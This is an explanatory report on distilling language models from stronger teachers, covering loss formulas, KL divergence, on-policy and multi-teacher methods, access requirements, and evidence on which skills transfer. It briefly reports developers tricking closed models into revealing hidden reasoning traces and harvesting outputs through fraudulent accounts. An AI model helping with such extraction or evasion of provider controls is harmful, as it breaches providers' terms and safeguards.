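# How far AI models trained on a stronger model's outputs depend on that model

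## What distillation is and who depends on whom

Distillation trains one artificial intelligence model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. Companies that own a large model use distillation to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Developers whose models trail the best ones use it to catch up, sometimes with permission from the teacher's owner and sometimes in breach of the owner's terms.

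A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token in existing text more likely. Distillation instead trains the model on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher.

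Given the text "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might put 90% on Canberra, 8% on Sydney and almost nothing on Lisbon. This full list of probabilities is a soft label. It shows that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Lisbon, which the student can't learn from the teacher's written answer, "Canberra". *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses "distillation" in the strict sense, where the student learns to predict the teacher's probabilities instead of the single correct token. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, people now use the word for any training on a stronger model's text, and "synthetic data" would describe the practice better.

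The form of distillation a developer can use depends on its access to the teacher. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it and read its next-token probabilities. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send questions and receive answers. The API hides the next-token probabilities, the training data and the model's design, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues noted in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). So a developer who distills a closed model trains mostly on the text it generates.

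Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the final answer. Open-weight reasoning models show it in full. Closed providers often hide it or show a summary, and Interconnects suggests that fear of distillation was behind Google's quick decision to stop showing its Gemini models' traces.

In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A follower is a developer in any country whose best model is less capable than frontier models.

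### Where teacher data enters a model

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. Two projects with public recipes give an idea of the sizes of these stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The figures below for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, built by the Allen Institute for AI, come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

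| Stage | K2-Horizon flagship | Olmo 3 Think, 7B | What a teacher can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 trillion tokens | 6 trillion tokens | Synthetic documents and worked problems |
| Midtraining | about 1.9 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Synthetic exercises, records of agents at work |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 330 billion tokens | about 2.3 million reasoning traces | Example answers and reasoning traces |
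| Reinforcement learning | five specialist models, then merged | about 105,000 prompts | Tasks, grades |

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computing power. The model starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, books and scientific papers. Developers sometimes add teacher text on purpose. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's pretraining tokens are synthetic, including reasoning traces for 250 million maths problems. The team left most of this material unchecked, reasoning that a wrong step is one bad token among many good ones. Teacher text can also enter by accident. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had pretrained its base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. Any developer who crawls the web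 after 2022 collects some ChatGPT output in the same way.

Midtraining is a newer stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, that trains the model on large amounts of selected or synthetic data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives the chip maker NVIDIA's reasons for adding it. Pretraining uses short passages and includes almost no agent records, which show a model working through a task with tools such as a terminal or a search engine. Fine-tuning uses mostly synthetic chat data, and too much of it can reduce the model's capacity to gain from reinforcement learning. NVIDIA therefore includes whole code repositories and a 10–15% share of agent records in midtraining. It saves the best agent records for fine-tuning and uses the rest in midtraining, including some from earlier teacher models.

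The agent records were a small share of the data, but they mattered a good deal. In a test on one NVIDIA model, midtraining on natural data alone raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 59.7 to 60.5, and adding the agent records raised it to 63.5. All versions had the same fine-tuning before they were scored. The first gain could be noise, since two versions of the unmodified starting model differed by about as much, but the larger gain is less likely to be.

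Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the pretrained model to reproduce example answers. Most outside teacher data enters at this stage. Olmo 3's 2.3 million traces came from two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Interconnects, whose author worked on the project, the whole SFT set is 20 billion tokens, about a third of one percent of the pretraining data. A teacher can therefore shape how a model works through problems with a small fraction of the model's total data. This makes collecting teacher outputs attractive, but it is also a reason to doubt that SFT alone transfers everything the teacher knows.

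In reinforcement learning, or RL, a model trains on its own attempts. With verifiable rewards, an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer scores each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek applied this directly to its base model, with no SFT, and the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Another model cannot make the attempts for the student, but it can write the tasks or grade the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that accounts it traced to DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader in this way.

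On-policy distillation is a hybrid method in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities along it. The K2 Team used this method with several teachers, instead of SFT, to finish training its smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters. The order of the stages also varies. The flagship model of the same family went through RL first and SFT last.

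### Three relations between teacher and student

A company that distils its own flagship owns both models, so it can use the soft labels and full reasoning traces without anyone's permission. Anthropic calls this legitimate and says that frontier labs routinely do it to make cheaper versions for customers. DeepSeek did it publicly in January 2025, when it released six small models trained on R1's outputs and reported that the 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions matched OpenAI's o1-mini.

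Learning from another developer's open-weight model, with permission, gives nearly the same technical access. In its release note for R1, DeepSeek (2025) put the model under the permissive MIT License and told users they could also train on the outputs of its API. Olmo 3's developers used this permission. Open weights have a great practical advantage for a follower because the owner can decline to release the next model but can't take back files that others have already downloaded. Borrowing between countries also runs in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

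Output harvesting, the third relation, means collecting a provider's outputs at scale to train another model. The provider is usually a closed rival whose terms prohibit the practice. Axios reported in *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) that OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models from its outputs. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and accuses three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access it.

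Breaking a provider's terms is not the same as breaking the law. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents to describe increasingly sophisticated Chinese use of American models' outputs. It also notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. American academics and open-model builders used to worry about breaking these terms too. According to Interconnects, that worry died down in 2024, and no provider has acted against the smaller builders.

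It is sometimes unclear whether developers may train a model on another model's outputs. Gudibande and colleagues gathered ChatGPT data for their experiments without using OpenAI's API, partly from about 90,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

### From small networks to DeepSeek-R1

The term "distillation" dates from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The three worked at Google and wanted a model small enough to run quickly for many users. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea, in which a single small model learned what a large group of models knew. They added a more general way to use the probabilities a big model gives to wrong answers. In their example, a model is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

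The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a small one, trained normally, made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. The researchers then repeated the distillation with every 3 removed from the small network's training set. It recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected its tendency to guess that digit too rarely. They chose the size of that correction by looking at the test results, so 87% is the fairer figure.

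The second episode began after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the spring of 2023, developers made Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala, GPT4All and other models by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. Vicuna's makers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. To check, Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained their own imitators. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tests of knowledge and coding. The researchers advised the open-source community to build better base models.

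People still cite that result against distillation in general, but it may not apply that broadly. The study's largest imitation set held 150 million tokens, less than a hundredth of Olmo 3's SFT data. Its conversations came from a chatbot of 2022 and 2023 that did not write long reasoning traces.

Distillation became a political subject in January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on the 20th, describing it as equal to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, because investors wondered whether cheap models would need fewer of its chips. On the 29th OpenAI told Axios, without providing evidence, that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had said the day before that there was "substantial evidence" of this.

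DeepSeek answered in September, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They conceded that the base model would have learned from any AI-written text on the web. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's training method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. Only DeepSeek's training data, which it has not published, would show whether it used them.

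### Two senses of dependence

Saying that a follower depends on frontier models can mean two things. The follower may need a teacher to reach a given level with given resources, but could still reach it without one by using more computing power, time or paid human work. Or it may need a teacher to keep improving, in which case its progress stalls once there is no stronger model left to learn from.

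Evidence of one kind of dependence may not be evidence of the other. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining only while the student's computing budget stays below a certain threshold, and only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses. That finding is about saving computing, and it would hold even if every follower could improve without a teacher. R1-Zero's gains on the AIME are evidence about the ability to improve, since the model had no example answers to copy. But it improved on problems whose answers a computer can check, and its base model had been trained on web pages that included some answers from OpenAI's models.

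Much of the public argument does not distinguish between the two. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. That would be true whether Claude's outputs merely saved those labs some months of work or were their only way forward. A government deciding whether to restrict access would want to know which. Interconnects would not call distillation a crucial factor in the same labs' fine-tuning and RL, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a lag in months. Both have a stake in the question. Anthropic sells Claude and campaigns for export controls on chips, while the Interconnects writer has built models on other companies' outputs.

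The question of how far a student model depends on its teacher breaks down into several narrower ones. Which abilities can a student learn from its teacher, and which must it learn through its own practice? Does the strongest teacher produce the best student, and can a student become stronger than its teacher? When is learning from a teacher cheaper than training alone, and how much of the price of a company's small models does that explain? How much of the followers' recent progress came from frontier outputs, and can providers stop them from collecting more? If providers succeed, or if the frontier slows or stops, do the followers stop too?

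## How a student is trained on a teacher's outputs

Developers have four main ways to use a teacher. They can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, train it on text the teacher has written, have the teacher score the student's text, or have the teacher set and mark exercises. These methods need different kinds of access to the teacher and fail in different ways.

### Matching soft labels

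In ordinary training on existing text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11.

Soft-label distillation uses the same text but a different target. Teacher and student both read the text, and at each position the loss compares their full lists of probabilities. If $q(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $p(a)$ is the student's, the loss is

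$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_a q(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.887. A perfect copy of the teacher would still have a loss of 0.802, because the teacher spreads its probability over more than one token. Training can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.085.

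Developers often add two settings. The first is the temperature, $\tau$. A model computes a raw score for every token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 flattens the result. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely tokens count for more. The other setting is a mixing weight, $\lambda$, which combines the soft-label loss with the ordinary one:

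$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\,\tau^2 L_{\text{soft}}(\tau)$$

The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller parameter changes that flattened probabilities produce. Busbridge and colleagues tested both settings in pretraining language models. At the model sizes they trained, using the soft labels alone ($\lambda = 1$) worked about as well as the best mixture and a temperature of 1 gave the best students, so the plain formula was enough.

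Matching a teacher's probabilities requires access to them at every position, which in practice usually means having the teacher's weights. The two models also normally have to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise their probabilities refer to different tokens. Researchers have tried to translate between tokenizers, with mixed success. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that matched probabilities byte by byte and ruined the indentation of a student's code until its developers left out the whitespace. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, says in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that the tokenizer requirement is one reason matching probabilities works best inside a company's own model family.

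### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The 0.085 in the example is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. It has two versions, which differ in whose probabilities supply the weights. Forward KL uses the teacher's:

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085$$

Reverse KL uses the student's, and turns each fraction over:

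$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = -0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 \approx 0.092$$

The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones.

Forward and reverse KL are close here because the two lists are similar. They differ more when the student gives almost no probability to a token that has substantial probability under the teacher. If the student's list were 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10, forward KL would be 0.43 and reverse KL only 0.18. If the two models swapped lists, so that the student gave 0.2 to a token to which the teacher gave 0.01, the two values would also swap. Forward KL therefore mainly penalizes a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher might produce, while reverse KL mainly penalizes it for giving too much to tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce.

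When a student can't copy the teacher exactly, training with forward KL and reverse KL leads it to different distributions. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has two separate humps and a student whose distribution can have only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads over both humps and puts a lot of probability in the gap between them, where the teacher has little. Under reverse KL, it covers one hump and misses the other.

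### Training on text the teacher wrote

A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's text instead. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, discards wrong answers where it can check them, and runs supervised fine-tuning on the rest. This uses the ordinary next-token loss, with the teacher's text in place of human-written text.

Training on a teacher's sampled answers is similar to soft-label training. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, about 70% of its answers would begin with a token to which it gives a probability of 0.7, and the student's average loss would approach the soft-label loss. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* makes this point about sampled text in general. Sampling is less efficient, however, because each answer shows only one token drawn from the teacher's probabilities at each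 position. The original 2016 version of the method instead trained the student on one answer to which the teacher gave a high probability, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The datasets have grown mainly because the answers have become longer. By Lambert's figures, Alpaca's 2023 dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning traces from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt. In the post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts a typical set at around a million prompts and says that finding good prompts is now often harder than getting the answers.

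For maths, code and agent work, most of the useful text is in the reasoning trace. Without the trace, the student has to learn to go straight from the question to the answer. Lambert thinks data without traces would be very hard to train on. He says that when closed providers stopped returning traces, some developers tried harder to trick the models into revealing them, and others switched to open-weight teachers.

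Training on a teacher's text also gives diminishing returns. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba on 400,000 OpenThoughts prompts and reached 60% on the 2024 AIME. Scores rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor. The lab estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts if the trend continued.

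### Errors the teacher never makes

Both methods described so far train the student on text it did not generate. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. A good teacher rarely makes arithmetic mistakes, so its outputs rarely show how to notice and correct one. When the student makes such a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

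The mathematics comes from imitation learning, the study of how programs learn from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the student differs from the expert at a small fraction $\epsilon$ of steps when it follows the expert's path. In the worst case, one early mistake spoils every later step, so the total error over $L$ steps can grow in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$, which quadruples when the length doubles. If the expert also corrects the student at the points the student reaches, and the student can recover from its mistakes, the total error grows only in proportion to $\epsilon L$. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, since they match probabilities and do not choose one right action at each step. Still, it suggests that exposure bias should matter most for long reasoning traces.

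### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation has the student write the text, so the training covers the situations that the student creates for itself. One round goes as follows:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the software records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the answer and returns the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens. It doesn't write anything, so one pass over the text is enough.
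3. For each token, the software subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The result is that token's reward.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

With the probabilities from the earlier example, the student's reward is +0.34 for the first token, −0.41 for the second and −0.69 for the third. It writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.092. This average is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising it reduces the divergence.

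Thinking Machines Lab compares the methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only whether you won each game. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of your own moves.

The teacher's marking can be precise. In one of the lab's examples, the student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as a sum. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens where the student's reasoning started to go wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the working before it. When the lab applied the method to its model that had scored 60%, the score rose to 70% after about 77,000 prompts.

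With this method, the student gets feedback only on the tokens it writes, so a token it never tries gets no reward. A negative reward doesn't identify the right token either. Song and Zheng note that an update against a bad token raises the scores of all the others in proportion to the probabilities the student already gave them. Developers therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which can introduce material the student wouldn't produce on its own. These limits may also partly explain why Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found that the reverse-KL version passes on very few facts. When they varied the source of the text and the direction of KL separately, however, student-written text specifically improved multi-step reasoning.

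The teacher can also give poor guidance. According to research that Song and Zheng cite, it continues a student's mathematical working less accurately as the working gets longer. Even when its advice is good, the teacher may prefer a step from which it could finish the problem but the student could not, as Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Follow the Teacher*. They weighted each of the teacher's preferences by whether it improved the student's own chance of success, and scored 2.4 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME than with the other methods they tried.

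On-policy distillation needs less information from the teacher than soft labels do, but the teacher has to be available throughout training. In *Motif 3* (2026), the South Korean developer Motif used only one number from the teacher per token, although its software could handle the full list of probabilities. A closed provider would still have to accept text the student had written and return probabilities for it. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes that training agents this way also requires the student to act in a live environment, such as a working code repository, to produce its text.

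### Learning from several specialists

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine the skills of specialist models trained separately in fields such as maths, software and following instructions. The method was developed at the phone maker Xiaomi and Peking University. The developer fine-tunes a base model on a broad mix of examples, then trains each specialist from that checkpoint with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned checkpoint also becomes the student. It answers prompts from every field, and the specialist in the relevant field scores each answer token by token.

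Ma and colleagues compared multi-teacher distillation with other ways of combining skills in a 30-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 0 is the starting student's level and 1 is the specialists' level, multi-teacher distillation scored 0.94. Reinforcement learning on all three fields at once scored 0.88, combining the specialists' parameters by arithmetic 0.86, and fine-tuning on text that the specialists had written 0.82.

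The advantage of on-policy training over fixed text may be smaller than that comparison suggests. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on fixed text did as well as the multi-teacher method. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain when the specialists have not moved far from the student. It also notes that learning from new teachers can weaken old abilities. To counter this, NVIDIA uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covers.

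Results depend heavily on how much the teacher differs from the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with a much larger and stronger teacher from Alibaba, the student's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 51% to 46%. In a variant that matched the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell to under 1%, though the two variants had performed about equally well with the team's own specialists. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), by contrast, found that matching several of the teacher's top tokens made training more stable than scoring only the token the student had written. It is therefore unclear whether matching more of the teacher's top tokens always helps.

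Developers that trail the frontier have widely adopted the method. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models whose developers used it. A company that trains its own specialist models needs no rival's permission for this step, but other companies' models may have contributed earlier. For example, in Ma and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b generated the initial fine-tuning answers for instruction following.

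### Imitating the on-policy method with text alone

Researchers have also looked for ways to train on the student's own text when the teacher is a black box that returns only words.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes GAD, an approach that trains a third model as a critic. The developer collects the teacher's answers once. The student then writes several answers to each prompt, and the critic learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. Those scores serve as rewards for the student, and the student and critic train in turn. As the student improves, the critic has to find subtler differences between the student's answers and the teacher's.

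The critic only has to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, but the student needs to know which of its own attempts was best. Cui and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on GPT-5's answers to everyday user conversations. For about 8.5% of the prompts, the critic gave all the student's attempts nearly the same score, so the reward carried almost no information. A penalty for bunched scores reduced that share to under 2%. Because the prompts were everyday chat, the result is weak evidence about long reasoning.

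Other methods keep the teacher involved. OVD sends the student's answers back to the teacher for a score in words, which Cui and colleagues consider effective but expensive. In DASD, the teacher continues a passage that the student began, so the student gets examples of how to continue its own text. Song and Zheng class this as only partly on-policy, because the collected passages stay fixed while the student changes. ROPD compares answers from the two models, turns the differences into a written list of criteria for each prompt, and rewards the student for meeting them. These methods replace feedback on each token with example text or a score for a whole answer, and none of them reconstructs the teacher's probabilities.

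### Teachers that grade and set exercises

A teacher can also help without writing answers for the student to copy. It can turn a few sample questions into thousands of new ones, compare two of the student's answers, or mark an attempt against a list of criteria. Marking extends reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing, where no unit test can check the result.

The main reason to use a model's preferences instead of human ones is that they are cheaper. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that one human preference between two answers costs from $1 to more than $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Human judgements vary more than a model's but have little consistent bias. A model's judgements can push the student in the same wrong direction every time, and models also tend to prefer their own writing.

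Grading quickly becomes expensive when the grader is a frontier model and the attempts are long. Ma and colleagues used about 175,000 attempts each for maths and instruction following in their reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that developers can't afford to use the strongest closed models as graders on that scale, and that the grades are too messy to help much. He thinks the grading Anthropic traced to DeepSeek involved few samples, probably to initialise an internal model or run a small training experiment. This is an informed guess, since DeepSeek has not explained what it did.

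### What access each method needs

The table compares the methods across five levels of access, from most open to most restricted. Each level includes those to its right. "Probabilities" means a service that scores any text the customer sends. The last column matters because a developer can keep using stored answers even if the provider closes its account.

| Method | Weights | Probabilities | Full traces | Summaries and answers | Answers only | When the teacher runs |
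|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels on existing text | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Once for each text |
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: most of the working is missing | Partly: all of the working is missing | Once, in advance |
| On-policy distillation, with one teacher or several | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Throughout training |
| Critic trained on teacher answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once, in advance |
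| Teacher scores or continues student text in words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeatedly, on student text |
| Teacher grades attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Throughout training |
| Teacher writes tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once, in advance |

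## Which abilities a student picks up and which it does not

The models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 learned its writing style much better than its knowledge. Later students also learned ways of working through problems, from reasoning traces and from their teachers' probabilities. New facts are harder to pass on. Researchers still disagree about whether distillation lets a student solve problems it could not solve before, or mostly makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

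### Style and knowledge in the 2023 imitations

Gudibande and colleagues, whose crowd workers rated the imitations highly, also measured how closely the imitations resembled ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also wrote a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, it did so 81% of the time. That is nearly as often as ChatGPT itself, which used a list again 83% of the time when it answered the same question a second time.

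Scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, fell instead. The 13-billion-parameter base model answered 20% correctly, and the version trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations answered 15%. ChatGPT itself scored 31%. In one example comparing two algorithms, the imitation model used the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

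The researchers then asked ChatGPT to write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the test. Training the same base model on these raised its score from 20% to 27%. A small amount of targeted data can therefore improve a narrow ability, although some of this gain may come from learning to give short answers.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to bring out what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning it on answers it has no basis for may even teach it to guess. Larger base models did better on every test, while adding more imitation data helped little. The imitation models inherited one useful trait, ChatGPT's caution, and wrote less toxic text than the base model.

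### What reasoning traces changed

DeepSeek trained its small models of January 2025 on R1's full reasoning traces instead of chat answers. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, includes test scores for one of them and for an Alibaba chat model built from the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

| Test | Alibaba's chat version | Version trained on R1's traces |
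|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 18.8 | 72.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.4 | 54.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 83.9 | 88.2 |
| Arena-Hard (quality of chat answers) | 74.5 | 60.8 |
| Multi-IF (following instructions in several languages) | 63.2 | 31.3 |

This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 result. The student gained most in maths and programming, only a little in general knowledge, and was worse than the ordinary version at chat. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two versions were fine-tuned on different data and the chat version answers without long working. Some of the gain probably comes from writing more before answering, which the student also learned from the traces. The result is also compatible with the 2023 explanation, since the base model may have seen most of the mathematics in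 pretraining and needed the traces to learn how to use it.

### Facts and skills in a controlled test

Ordinary benchmarks can't show which abilities a student picked up from its teacher, because most questions need both facts and reasoning, and nobody can check everything a model saw in pretraining. Tang and Yang avoided these problems by inventing the facts. Each fact is a table that assigns an output digit to every pair of digits. The tables are filled in at random, so a model can't work out one entry from the others and has to memorise it. A question names a table and gives two four-digit numbers, and the model looks up the pair of digits at each of the four positions. For example, table 3 applied to 1234 and 5678 gives 9025.

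The skill is combining seven table lookups. In a chain, each step uses the previous result. In a branching tree, the model works out separate branches and then has to go back for an earlier result to join them. After the students had learned 20 of the 25 tables and how to solve chains, they scored close to zero on the other five tables and on trees.

The teachers were copies of the student with extra training. One learned the five missing tables, one learned trees using only the old tables, and one learned both. As a control, the researchers also distilled from an unchanged copy of the student. They used on-policy distillation with reverse KL on four models from three families, with between 0.6 and 7 billion parameters.

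On tree shapes that appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the distillation, students of the tree teacher averaged 79.1%, against 0.7% for the control. Students of the facts teacher averaged 13.1% on single questions about the new tables and 0.5% on chains of such questions. The chain result adds little, since a student that gets most single lookups wrong will almost never get seven right in a row.

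The 13.1% may understate what the students learned, because an answer counted only if all four digits were correct. In one published example, the student wrote 0135 when the answer was 8135. But the training curves levelled off well below the teacher's level, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap.

Switching to forward KL divergence raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's score on single new facts from 11% to 54%, and that of Google's Gemma-2-2B from 33% to 94%. Forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher favours. For facts, it hardly mattered whether the student or the teacher had written the training text, but for trees, text written by the student helped in most comparisons. Of the mixed objectives tested, ToDi, which weights the two directions of KL token by token, did best on both tasks, with 64% on facts and 86%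 on unseen trees.

Training on a closed model's text is close to forward KL on text the teacher wrote, and facts did transfer under those conditions. The failure to pass on facts is therefore specific to one popular form of distillation, and gives a closed provider no particular protection against output harvesting. A harvester is still limited by coverage, because it would have to ask about each fact it wanted, just as every distillation run for the new tables included questions about them.

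Tang and Yang also ran a test with real questions. They collected 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, which a 4-billion-parameter student could not have seen in pretraining, and 201 competition maths problems.

| Model | 2026 facts | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Teacher trained on the facts | 84.6% | 13.9% |
| Student of the facts teacher | 9.6% | 19.4% |
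| Teacher trained on maths | 12.2% | 43.8% |
| Student of the maths teacher | 10.8% | 23.9% |

The student clearly failed to learn the facts, since it picked up almost none of the answers despite practising on the test questions with a teacher that could answer most of them. The maths result is weaker than it looks. The gain of 6.5 points is 13 problems out of 201, and the student of the facts teacher also gained four maths problems, which gives some idea of the noise. The researchers used a single random seed for every run. Their teachers were also the same size as their students, so the experiment doesn't show how well a small student picks up the knowledge of a much larger model.

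### More reliable, or able to do more

A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will usually fail on a single try but has a 91% chance of solving it at least once in 48 tries. Researchers therefore report both the success rate of a single attempt and the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts, which this section calls its reach. If distillation raises a student's single-attempt success rate but leaves its reach unchanged, the student has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

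*Solving Without Stopping* (2026), by researchers at the University of Luxembourg and two partner institutions, measured both. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into three smaller ones and tested them on two sets of competition problems and one set of school word problems, with 32 or 48 attempts at each problem. An attempt counted as correct if any of the answers it marked was right.

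| Student and mode | One attempt, before → after | Reach, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, long reasoning | 53.2% → 65.1% | 76.8% → 85.5% |
| 1.7B, long reasoning | 35.8% → 39.2% | 66.4% → 62.8% |
| 0.6B, long reasoning | 23.8% → 29.4% | 59.1% → 52.1% |
| 4B, direct answers | 42.7% → 54.9% | 73.6% → 79.1% |
| 1.7B, direct answers | 29.4% → 44.0% | 64.6% → 72.5% |
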